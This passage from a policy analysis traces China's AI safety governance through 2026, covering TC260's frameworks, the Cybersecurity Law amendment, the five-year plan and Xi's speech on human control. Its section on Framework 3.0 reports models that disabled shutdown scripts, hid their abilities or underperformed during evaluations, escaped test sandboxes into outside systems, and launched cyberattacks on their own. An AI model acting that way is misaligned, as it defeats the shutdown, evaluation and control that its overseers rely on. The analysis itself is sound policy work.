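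One of the framework's remedies, already proposed in 2024, was to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. But a model trained without a dangerous paper can still retrieve it through a search and explain it to someone who could not have understood it alone, which is the route the framework had just described. To prevent that, a developer would have to control what the model can retrieve or make it refuse the request, and then test whether the controls work.

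Sheehan and Singer did not list cyberattacks among the main changes. TC260's first framework had already covered cyberattacks and the use of AI to design cyber weapons.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer on the framework, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of its most important updates. Hong wrote that it had brought existential risks, such as AI-made weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour, into policy considerations. A regulator could now cite an official Chinese document when proposing a test for these dangers, but the framework did not require any company to run one.

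### Open-source models

Chinese companies had released many powerful open-source models by the autumn of 2025. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or retrain it. Sheehan and Singer called Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks this creates.

TC260 warned that a defect in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. This measure addresses inherited defects but does little about criminals, who can retrain a model for fraud or hacking even if the original has no defect.

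Other safeguards in the framework also work poorly for open models. Geopolitechs lists the ability to return to an earlier version among the research-stage measures, and kill switches among the technical ones. A developer can use neither on copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. The only dependable time to check an open model for dangerous abilities is before release, which strengthens the case for mandatory early testing.

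Less than three weeks before TC260 published its warning, the State Council had released a plan that promised a "thriving open-source ecosystem" and encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' degrees. TC260 could point out the danger, but proposing to restrict releases would have gone against government policy.

### The grading of risks

TC260's five levels of risk are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC, an assessor considers the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

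The level of intelligence is the most interesting of these factors because it comes close to making a model's capability a trigger for oversight. The other two depend on use. A very capable model that a laboratory runs only for its own researchers would score high on intelligence and low on scale. It might rank below a popular but mediocre chatbot if a regulator averaged the factors, but it could rank near the top if the highest factor decided the level. The choice of formula would largely determine whether grading broadened oversight or focused it on frontier models.

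Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. SESEC gives its title as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "application" suggests that the standard will grade AI by how it is used, though a title is weak evidence of a standard's contents. Sheehan and Singer described the grading scheme as still high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". They noted that TC260 expected regulators in each sector to adapt it. A hospital regulator, for example, would have little reason to examine a general-purpose model that no hospital was using.

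### What analysts expected from the framework

Geopolitechs compared the first framework to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. In the second, TC260 added more than 30 measures for particular stages, such as checking outside tools for weaknesses before deployment and keeping logs during operation, but the framework remained voluntary. Geopolitechs also said that the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules since its generative AI measures and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence.

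Sheehan and Singer compared the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but thought China would probably turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. They cited the standards plan of January 2025 and the labelling standards that had since taken effect as evidence that this had begun.

The labelling example shows that China can turn a technical policy into binding rules quickly, but not that Framework 1.0 caused those rules, because TC260 began working on labels before the framework. Labelling also concerns content control, where regulators had the most experience. A standard for testing whether a model can deceive its developers would be much harder to write. Sheehan and Singer recognised this difficulty, calling the science of such measurements immature in China and elsewhere.

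Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 was writing mainly for Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers, not for foreigners. There is some evidence that it had foreign readers in mind. TC260 published an official English version, as it had in 2024, and had tied the first framework to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Hong told China Daily that the second version brought China closer to international norms. But TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations the following week, where China presented a different initiative on AI cooperation. That choice supports Sheehan and Singer's conclusion, as does the invitation to draft a grading standard, which would have made little sense if the document were meant only to impress foreigners.

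In their view, control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they did not expect that priority to change. They thought China still gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. But they saw the technical detail as a sign that officials might be starting to take seriously safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

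### How AI entered the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016 and took effect in June 2017. The CAC consulted the public on amendments in September 2022 and again in March 2025. The NPC Standing Committee reviewed a draft in September 2025 and passed the amendment on 28 October, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026.

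The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed an article on AI only after the September review. According to the committee's report, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the idea came from some members of the Standing Committee, local authorities and members of the public, who wanted the law to respond to the rapid growth of AI. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported that China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier.

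The Party's influence is easier to see in the language. China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025), which reports on a briefing by the legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, describes the aim as healthy and orderly development that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The same terms were used at Xi's April study session. The committee also said that one reason for amending the law as a whole was to carry out the Central Committee's decisions. But it did not mention the plenum's sentence on AI safety, and because the AI article was added late, the amendment is unlikely to have begun as a way to implement that sentence.

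### Article 20 beside the Party's wording

The new Article 20 has two paragraphs. The first contains six clauses, all with "the state" as their subject. The table compares the wording of CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) with the nearest passages in the July 2024 plenum decision and the April 2025 readout.

| Article 20: "The state…" | Nearest Party wording |
|---|---|
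| "supports basic theoretical research in artificial intelligence (AI)" | April 2025: overcome weakness in basic theory |
| "and the research and development of key technologies such as algorithms" | April 2025: advance high-end chips and foundational software |
| "advances the construction of infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power" | April 2025: develop data resources and computing infrastructure |
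| "improves AI ethical norms" | April 2025: speed up work on ethical criteria |
| "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision" | July 2024: "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence"; April 2025: build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" |
| "promotes the application and healthy development of AI" | April 2025: concentrate on applications |

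The second paragraph commits the state to supporting the use of AI to improve cybersecurity, but adds nothing on supervising AI.

The fifth clause, the most relevant here, is weaker than the plenum's sentence in one respect, because the Central Committee had ordered the state to set up a system and the legislature wrote only of strengthening supervision. The committee's proposal, made four days before the final vote, had been slightly closer to the plenum's wording, with a separate phrase about innovating and enhancing "AI safety supervision". In the final text, lawmakers merged supervision into the phrase on monitoring and assessment and added the word "application" to the last clause. These changes may have been only stylistic.

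Article 20 also omits early warning and emergency response. The law already had a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response for cybersecurity incidents, which the amendment left unchanged. Under that chapter, provincial authorities can order a network operator to remove a hazard. The chapter would probably apply if an AI agent broke into a power company's computers, but it would not apply if a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, because the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and their data safe.

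### A task for the state

Article 20 is in the law's chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, next to articles on data technology and public education. It does not require developers to test, report or refrain from anything, and the chapter on penalties attaches no fine to it, so a company cannot break it.

The same law imposes a binding duty on sellers of key network equipment. Article 25 requires them to have the equipment certified or tested before they put it on the market. If they don't, Article 63 allows regulators to stop the sale, confiscate the proceeds and impose a fine of up to five times their value. In serious cases the company can lose its licence. Lawmakers added Article 63 in the same amendment, but they did not extend the testing requirement to AI models.

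AI companies do have other duties under the law, because it treats anyone who owns or manages a network, or provides services through one, as a network operator. Operators must protect their systems against intruders, keep logs for at least six months and prepare emergency plans. The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. These duties apply to a laboratory whether or not the public can use its models, but they are meant to keep attackers out of its network and don't require it to find out whether its models could attack other networks.

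Article 24 comes somewhat closer, requiring providers to fix and report "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" that they discover in their network products and services. Given the terms before it, "other risks" seems to mean flaws that leave a product open to attack, though a determined regulator might argue that it includes a model's hacking ability. Because the duty covers only risks that providers discover, a provider that never tests for dangerous abilities has nothing to report.

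Outside readers interpreted the article differently. The Library of Congress summarised it as affirming state support for AI development, while China Daily promised stronger oversight in its headline. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) treated it as part of a turn towards regulating AI sector by sector. The Library of Congress describes the clauses better, since most of them promote AI. Caixin's reading fits TC260's plan to let each regulator adapt the committee's grading scheme.

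Article 20 may still give the CAC the legal grounds that a ministry's measures need and a Party decision cannot supply. The CAC could now cite the state's task of strengthening AI supervision when it writes a measure on testing models. Critics could answer that a general task for the state does not authorize the CAC to impose any particular duty on a company. The CAC would avoid much of that argument if the legislature wrote the duty into a law or the State Council issued its own regulation.

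## The Fourth Plenum recommendations and the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 to March 2026

The Central Committee held its Fourth Plenum in Beijing from 20 to 23 October 2025, ending five days before the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. The committee adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In March 2026 the National People's Congress adopted the plan's outline, a much longer text based on the recommendations.

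The Central Committee's Fourth Plenum recommendations contain one sentence on governing AI. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan has more, including the monitoring, warning and response that Xi had ordered in April 2025. But all this appears in a part on digital development, and the part on national security does not mention AI.

### How the drafters worked

In his explanation to the plenum, Xi said the Politburo had set up a drafting group in January 2025, with himself as head and four other members of its Standing Committee as deputies. The group first met on 11 February. The Party commissioned studies on 35 topics, and an online consultation drew more than 3 million comments, which officials condensed into about 1,500 suggestions.

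The Politburo's study session on AI therefore fell in the middle of the drafting. The drafting group had six months to adopt Xi's wording on AI risk, so it probably knew it was leaving that wording out. But it also had to cover the whole economy in one document, so the short passage on AI does not prove that anyone objected to a longer one.

Xi called the recommendations the guiding document for the five years. The outline, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed on 14 March, sets the government's priorities and is meant to guide companies and other organisations, though it does not bind them.

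### AI in the recommendations

The Central Committee (中共中央, 2025) issued the recommendations. Their main passage on AI, in an item on "Digital China", calls for breakthroughs in theory and core technology, a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and full use of AI Plus. It also calls for China to "seize the commanding heights" (抢占制高点) in applying AI to industry.

The sentence on governance comes after all of this. In it, the Central Committee tells officials to strengthen AI governance (加强人工智能治理) and to improve laws, policies, application norms and ethical criteria. Elsewhere, it lists AI, data, biology and space among the emerging fields in which the state should build up national security capacity.

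### AI in the outline

The Chinese text of the outline uses the word for AI, 人工智能, 30 times outside the boxes that list projects. The table covers all 30, with a key phrase from each passage and an English paraphrase.

| Subject | Chapter | Key phrase | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 8 | 人工智能……科技战略部署 | Strategic research | 1 |
| | 11 | 超常规布局人工智能……学科专业 | Exceptional expansion of degree subjects | 1 |
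| | Part 4, opening | 深化拓展“人工智能+” | Deepen and expand AI Plus | 1 |
| | 12 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Better models, and paths towards general AI | 3 |
| | 12 | 人工智能语料库 | Collections of training text | 1 |
| | 13, opening | 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点 | Lead in industrial use | 3 |
| | 13 | 人工智能应用中试基地 | Innovation hubs and pilot-testing bases | 2 |
| | 13 | 人工智能的就业创造效应 | Use in education, and new jobs | 2 |
| | 13 | 人工智能大模型部署应用 | Large models in government offices | 1 |
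| | 17 | 推进人工智能应用 | Use in public procurement | 1 |
| | 22 | 拓展海外应用场景 | Chinese AI companies abroad | 1 |
| Governance at home | 12 | 训练数据合理使用制度 | Rules on fair use of training data | 1 |
| | 14, opening | 人工智能治理 | Strengthen AI governance | 1 |
| | 14 | 全生命周期风险管理制度 | Laws, ownership of AI output, risk management | 3 |
| | 41 | 对就业的影响 | Respond to effects on employment | 1 |
| International | 14 | 人工智能治理框架 | Global governance, help for the Global South | 4 |
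| | 23 | 合作新空间 | Belt and Road cooperation | 1 |
| | 24 | 国际规则的中国方案 | Chinese proposals for international rules | 1 |
| Security | 13 | 人工智能赋能安全治理 | AI as a tool for security work | 1 |

Of the 30 uses, 17 concern development, six domestic governance and six international matters. The remaining one concerns how AI can help the security services and emergency managers, such as through faster warnings and better command decisions, and none of the 30 concerns protecting the country from AI.

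A word count is a crude measure because it misses "embodied intelligence", which the planners treat as a future industry, and the military's unmanned "intelligent" forces. It also leaves out the boxes, though these have the same emphasis as the main text. Mentions in the boxes probably explain why Flanders-China's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* counted more than 50 in the draft.

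The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, includes a box on frontier science. It lists AI chips and software, then research on interpretability (why a model produces a given output) and on AI "data governance and security". This research could help with safety, but the plan sets no target for it. Another box sets out AI Plus under six headings. The governance section covers the use of AI in policing, market supervision and disaster relief. The consumption section encourages "companionship-oriented" apps, at a time when the CAC was finishing a measure to restrict them.

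### Which of Xi's phrases survived

The next table follows the wording on risk and regulation from the April 2025 readout through both plan documents.

| April 2025 readout | Recommendations | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| "Unprecedented" risks and challenges (前所未遇) | Dropped | Dropped |
| Speed up rule-making (加紧) | Dropped; "improve" (完善) only | Dropped; "improve" (完善) only |
| Laws, policies, application norms, ethical criteria (法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则) | Same four, same order | Same four, same order |
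| Technology monitoring (技术监测) | Dropped | Safety monitoring (安全监测) |
| Early warning for risks (风险预警) | Dropped | Same |
| Emergency response (应急响应) | Dropped | Same |
| "Build" (构建) the three systems | Dropped | "Improve" (健全) a risk-control system that covers all three |
| Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控) | Dropped | Dropped |
| A "beneficial, safe, and fair" direction (有益、安全、公平) | Dropped | A beneficial, safe and fair environment |

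The October recommendations omitted the three systems, but the plan adopted in March included them. By then they had also appeared in the State Council's AI Plus opinions and in Xi's January speech on future industries, so the phrase was evidently still in use. The omission was probably made to shorten the text rather than to signal a change in policy.

Two changes in wording could matter. "Technology monitoring" suggests tracking what new models can do, while "safety monitoring" might mean little more than counting incidents after products are in use. The change from "build" to "improve" doesn't reliably show that the systems were already in place, because Chinese planners use the verb 健全 ("improve") so freely.

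The omission of "controllable" is more striking, because the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" had been in official AI policy since 2017. The outline uses "controllable" for software, supply chains and finance, where it mostly means independence from foreigners or limited losses, but not for the behaviour of AI.

### What the government added

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 expands the Central Committee's one sentence on governance from October 2025 into most of a section in chapter 14. Officials are to improve algorithm filing, transparency management and safety assessment. They should also explore rules on who owns AI-generated work and on how developers, operators and users share responsibility. The section ends with a promise to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information.

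Most of this extends what the CAC was already doing. The main exception is a risk management system for AI's "full life cycle" (全生命周期). A model's life cycle begins before its public release, so a binding version could cover the research and internal use that the generative AI measures exempt. But the planners wrote only of *promoting* the establishment of such a system, a weaker commitment than establishing one. The same section calls for grading how people apply a technology (技术应用分级管理), which would tie the strictest rules to use rather than capability.

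Chapter 12 also includes the phrase "model capability assessment system" (模型能力评估体系), which a frontier regulator could use. It comes at the end of a section on better algorithms, where the plan also encourages AI agents and tells researchers to look for a path to general AI, but does not mention dangerous capabilities. In the previous section, the plan proposes a feasibility study for very large computing clusters, again without any safety condition.

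Neither the main text nor the two boxes with the most on AI give any agency the job of supervising AI safety, or set a project or numerical target for it. The chapter on objectives defines a stronger "national security barrier" partly through figures for grain (about 1.45 trillion jin, or 725 million tonnes) and energy production (equal to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal), but it has no equivalent figure for AI.

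### A move out of public security

The July 2024 plenum's instruction to create an AI safety supervision system came under "public security governance", in the same sentence as cybersecurity. Chapter 53 of the outline, on the same subject, covers food and drugs, workplace accidents and disaster relief, but not AI. Cybersecurity has its own section in chapter 52, which doesn't mention AI either. The name of the system that the plenum ordered, 人工智能安全监管制度, does not appear anywhere in the main text. The nearest equivalent is a "safety regulatory framework" in chapter 14, which is for new technologies and new kinds of business in general.

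The planners wrote nothing about AI as direct as their call in chapter 53 for strict supervision of biotechnology "R&D and application", in EUCLERA's translation. That wording covers even a laboratory with no customers.

The recommendations listed AI among the fields where the state needs more security capacity. The outline's chapter on national security keeps the instruction about "emerging fields" but drops the list. Officials will presumably still count AI as one of these fields, since it is among the 20 in Xi's holistic national security concept. The planners may have moved AI simply because the outline has a whole part on digital policy, where they put nearly everything about AI. Even so, the plan on its own gives the impression that AI safety is about keeping markets orderly rather than preventing disasters.

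### Whether officials will be judged on it

The outline's last two chapters offer some support for the view that a place in a five-year plan turns a slogan into a task officials must answer for. Every region and ministry must draw up work arrangements concrete enough to assess, and must report its progress to the Central Committee. The government must evaluate the plan halfway through and at the end, and report the results to the legislature or its Standing Committee. Auditors and the Party's discipline inspectors also monitor implementation. Some ministry has probably had to write down what it will do about AI risk, though the public may never see the document.

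The 15th Five-Year Plan requires officials to divide up and enforce responsibility for binding targets and for work on public services, the environment and security (安全保障). For expected targets and industrial development, they need only create favourable conditions. AI governance is on neither list. Chapter 52 uses 安全保障 for grain, finance and cybersecurity, so there would have been a good case for giving AI supervision the stricter treatment if it had stayed among the security chapters. Because it is in the digital part, either treatment could apply.

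Officials told to "improve" a risk-control system are also hard to judge, because they can cite almost any meeting or guideline as progress. By contrast, the plan sets a 17 percent cut in carbon intensity, so a province that misses its share has to explain a measurable shortfall.

Judging by its text, the plan treats AI mainly as a means of growth, and governance as a condition that growth should meet. The opening of chapter 14 comes close to saying this, calling on officials to combine promoting development with regulating it in order to create a good environment for development. TechForge's *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026) similarly describes the plan as a programme for chips, models and adoption. The governance passages can still have force. Food safety is also a condition of selling food, and China enforces it with inspectors and prison sentences.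 How much force the AI passages have depends on what the state builds to enforce them, which an outline can't settle.

### The plans that come next

The outline provides for national "special plans" on particular subjects, to be written and carried out alongside it, and one for AI could settle the question. It would support the stricter view if it made one ministry responsible for monitoring, set a date for an early warning system to start work, and included a measurable target, such as the share of the most capable models tested before release. If it set targets only for computing power and adoption, AI safety would still be a condition that nobody measures.

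Chongqing's plan is an example of the weaker kind. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), which the city government issued on 31 July, sets two numerical goals for 2030: core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan, and an adoption rate above 90 percent for AI agents and new smart devices. Its safety goal is a "basically sound" (基本健全) governance system and regulatory framework. 重庆市发展和改革委员会's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, a draft plan on AI Plus from the city's planning commission, does give safety one of its nine chapters, with sections on legal rules, risk prevention and classified supervision, but the chapter takes up only about four of 64 pages. A city has no power to regulate the country's leading developers, so Chongqing's plans are only a rough guide to what the central government might write.

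There was no clear sign of a national special plan for AI safety by late 2026. Chongqing's officials cited "relevant national plans" as a basis for their own plan but named none on AI. They probably would have named one if it had existed and been public, but not every such plan is published. On 3 November, eight months after the legislature adopted the five-year plan's outline, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission told a press conference on the plan that China would establish safety standards for AI's whole life cycle and speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, Caixin reported.

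## 2026: Xi's speech on human control, rules for AI agents and the third safety framework

The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 encouraged both AI agents and companion apps. Within six months, Chinese regulators had finished binding rules for companion services and issued guidance on agents. In July, Xi told an international audience in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. In September, the standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which describes models that refuse to shut down. Of the year's main texts, only the companion rules place legal duties on companies.

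| Date in 2026 | Text or project | Responsible body | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, in force July | Measure on AI companions | CAC | Binding |
| May | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC, jointly with others | Guidance |
| June | Security levels for assistant agents | Xinhua's website, CAICT and others | Voluntary |
| July | Safety benchmark for AI models | A research centre led by MIIT | In preparation |
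| July | Speech in Shanghai | Xi | No duties on companies |
| September | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Voluntary |

### Companions and agents

The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the CAC's measure on AI companions, in force since July, bans AI partners for minors. The measure covers AI companions even if they run on weak models, but not far more capable models used for other purposes, such as writing software.

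Concern about emotional dependence soon extended from apps to robots. In September TC260 warned that people might mistake the identity of a humanlike machine, become attached to it or let it manipulate them. It also noted that it may be unclear who is responsible when a care robot causes harm.

In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Cowhig translates the title as *Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. This suggests that the drafters wanted to restrain agents but also to promote their use, in line with the State Council's adoption targets.

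According to The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. If a company told an office agent to free up storage and the agent started deleting the accounts, the developer's system would have to detect the deletions, pause the agent, cut off its access to the files and restore them from a copy. This depends on detecting the problem in time, which is hard if the agent works quickly or leaves no clear record.

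The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system flaws. The phrase seems to cover ordinary failures at work, probably including the office agent example, as well as the scenario in TC260's first framework, in which an AI seeks power for itself.

Users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, but it is unclear how this would work in practice. Users would lose most of the benefit of an agent if they had to approve every step, but if they approved only the goal, the agent would make the dangerous choices itself. A workable rule would have to identify which actions need a person's consent, such as paying money or deleting records.

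The guidelines, like the State Council's AI Plus opinions, create no legal duties of their own, although The Straits Times wrote that they "require" these improvements. To fine a developer for having no way to stop an agent, a regulator would have to rely on another text, perhaps the Cybersecurity Law's requirement to prepare emergency plans.

On 10 June, Xinhua's website, CAICT and other contributors published a more detailed guide that sets five security levels for assistant agents. At the first level, an agent has basic protection and meets the minimum legal requirements. At the third, it has safeguards throughout its life cycle, and at the fifth, it should withstand advanced and persistent attackers. Assessors check documents and settings and try to break in.

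The guide is stricter for sensitive work. A person must review any operation that moves money, and an agent's medical advice may not replace a licensed doctor's. Agents in government offices need both ideological content checks and human review. The levels mainly measure how well an agent is protected and how easily someone can trace its actions, so an agent with a high level may still have an underlying model with dangerous abilities. Xinhua also had an interest in the result, because the guide recommends connecting agents to an authoritative source of knowledge and the drafting team presented Xinhua's own material as suitable.

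### The industry ministry's benchmark

On 13 July the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

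The benchmark is to cover content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will feed models many automatically generated inputs, and people will review the results. They will look for false answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety limits.

The centre plans to test for 31 risks in five categories. Both numbers match the 2025 national standard for generative AI, so the benchmark probably covers mostly the same risks. None of the six dimensions is a model's ability to hack, deceive or escape. Jailbreak tests could still help prevent severe harm if, for example, the testers ask for instructions to build a weapon.

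The benchmark's main contribution may be to let someone other than the companies compare their models, on a shared platform run by a state research centre. Under the 2024 version of the generative AI standard, companies could assess their own services. In July, however, the centre was still looking for partners.

### Xi in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July. In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to the ethical problems of technology, and how everyone can benefit from AI as the divide between countries keeps widening.

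Xi answered with four "observations", on openness and economic growth, safety, the diversity of civilisations, and global governance. On safety, he said that AI should be a trusted tool for humanity. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control".

Xi had called for these systems and for human control before, but he now called for both together in a keynote speech, four months after the five-year plan left out the goal of keeping AI controllable. The speech makes it less likely that the omission reflected a change of policy.

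Xi also used stronger language, saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, took this as a warning that AI could escape human control. That is a fair reading, since there would be no need to forestall something impossible.

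MIRI also presented the speech as evidence that China wanted to coordinate on AI. Xi asked for a global framework based on consensus, but he did not propose slowing down. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability". Immediately after the passage on human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others.

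Xi announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. He linked it to the needs of the Global South and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

### A third framework after a year of escapes

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September at the opening of the annual Cybersecurity Week, a day after the state security minister's article on AI risks. The drafters worked under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). They included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support.

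Since the second framework, models had become better at long tasks and at using other software, and companies were selling them as office and personal assistants and as agents built into phones. During 2026, models from American and Chinese developers had also broken out of test environments, and some had entered real outside systems.

When the framework was released, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, was calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). TC260 wanted tighter control without a slower pace, and the framework's principles described promoting AI innovation and development as the first task.

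#### AI that improves itself

In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models and algorithms learn to optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. It asked whether the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what people can foresee and control, and called for vigilance.

Framework 2.0 had raised the possibility of a sudden leap in capability, but TC260 now described self-improvement as already under way. The committee also called for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. These requests are still modest, since officials can be vigilant and fund research without asking a laboratory to report how much of its research its own models do.

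#### Models that resist shutdown or hide what they can do

The framework lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" as a flaw in models themselves, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. TC260 warned that, to finish a task, a model may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass protections, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

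A box gives three kinds of example from industry reports, without naming a developer:

- After an order to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- On discovering that they were in an evaluation, some models deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a better result.
- To raise their test scores, some models used flaws in the test environment to get past its barriers and break into real systems outside.

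In 2024 TC260 presented loss of control as a future scenario, but by 2026 it was treating related behaviour as a defect that people had already observed. Engineers can try to reproduce a defect such as a disabled shutdown script, whereas a prediction that machines will seize power is much harder to test.

TC260 concluded that such behaviour undermines safety evaluation and people's ability to control and interrupt a system. This is a serious problem for China's existing tests. The generative AI standard relies on a model's answers to sampled questions, and MIIT's benchmark will also judge models by their behaviour under test. If a model can recognise a test, a good score may only mean that it behaves well during testing.

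#### Autonomous cyberattacks

TC260 gave cyberattacks their own section, which lists three dangers. First, people with little skill can now launch complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language. Second, traditional defences, which look for known patterns, may fail against attacks that adapt. Third, an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may launch an attack on its own.

Unlike ordinary cybercrime, the last danger need not involve a criminal. An agent that has permission to run programs and use the internet might try to get past another company's security to reach its goal. TC260 said that in serious cases this could cause a large cyber incident without warning. A second box reports that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

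TC260's account applies equally to a Chinese AI agent with a Chinese owner and a harmless task, whereas the state security minister's warning was about foreign models and hostile groups.

#### Agents, robots and open models

Framework 3.0 lists four ways agents can go wrong. An agent may misuse its identity or permissions, misunderstand or abandon its goal, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or rely on false or stolen memories. The committee added an appendix on managing these risks. It fills nine of the Chinese edition's 48 pages, about three times as many as the appendix on grading risks.

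TC260 covers robots and other embodied AI in a separate section, which addresses faulty sensors, physical injuries and failures that spread from one machine to the rest of a group. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the separate treatment of agents and robots marked a structural change in governance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he said that what agents do in virtual space now has effects in the physical world.

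TC260 was also more specific about open and closed models. Outsiders find it hard to check the safety rules of a closed model's developer, while users of an open model can remove or weaken its safeguards. The framework also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, according to the television interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Because the framework is voluntary, this prohibition is unlikely to stop criminals, but it may help companies write their terms of use.

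Open models also have defensive uses. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI agents because more restricted American models were less useful for the work. Limits meant to stop attackers may also slow down the people investigating them, which complicates the case for restricting open releases.

### Which lines came from Xi

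The preface says the document is meant to help answer the four questions of the times, which Xi had asked in Shanghai 59 days earlier. Other phrases follow his speech closely.

| Xi, July | TC260, September | Place in Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent connectivity, human-machine collaboration, cross-sector integration" | 万物智联、人机协同、跨界融合 | Preface |
| "strengthen risk-awareness" and keep AI "secure and controllable" | 强化风险意识、确保安全可控 | Preface |
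| Laws, "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response" | 法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 | Principle on preventing loss of control |
| "always under human control" | 始终处于人类控制之下 | Principle on preventing loss of control |
| A "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" | 早日形成具有广泛共识的全球治理框架 | Principle on cooperation |

One small difference is that Xi said countries should "put in place" the legal and warning systems, while TC260 wrote only of promoting their construction (推动构建).

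The lines borrowed from Xi's speech are all in the preface and the principles. His influence is much harder to find in the list of risks, which includes disabled shutdown scripts, models that hide their abilities and agents that launch their own attacks. Xi's four observations mention none of these, and they more likely came from the drafters' reading of recent incidents and research. TC260 had published a framework every September since 2024, so a third would probably have appeared without the speech.

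### How the grading works

TC260 kept Framework 2.0's three criteria for grading risk, which SESEC described as setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Officials and companies are supposed to match their precautions to the risk grade.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a power company wants an agent that can find faults in a city's electricity grid and switch lines on and off.

1. The assessor looks at the setting. Electricity is critical infrastructure and a wrong decision could cut off a hospital, so the risk on this axis is high.
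2. Next comes the level of intelligence. The agent can plan several steps ahead, but it works with a fixed set of tools and cannot write its own programs. A middle rating would be reasonable.
3. The scale of use is less obvious. Only 40 engineers operate the agent, but two million residents depend on it. A count of users would give a low rating, and a count of the people affected would give a high one.
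4. The assessor combines the three ratings. Framework 2.0 had five levels, and the setting alone could justify the fourth, "major", for this agent.
5. The company chooses matching precautions. It might require an engineer to approve each switch, keep a record of every action and make sure that staff can run the grid by hand.

These ratings are judgements, and another assessor could defend different ones. The method is also difficult to use for frontier models. If the company replaced the agent's model with a much more capable one, only the intelligence rating would change, and the assessor would have to measure the new model's abilities to set it. But TC260 warned that some models hide their abilities during evaluations, so the most deceptive model might receive too low a grade.

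### The sandbox

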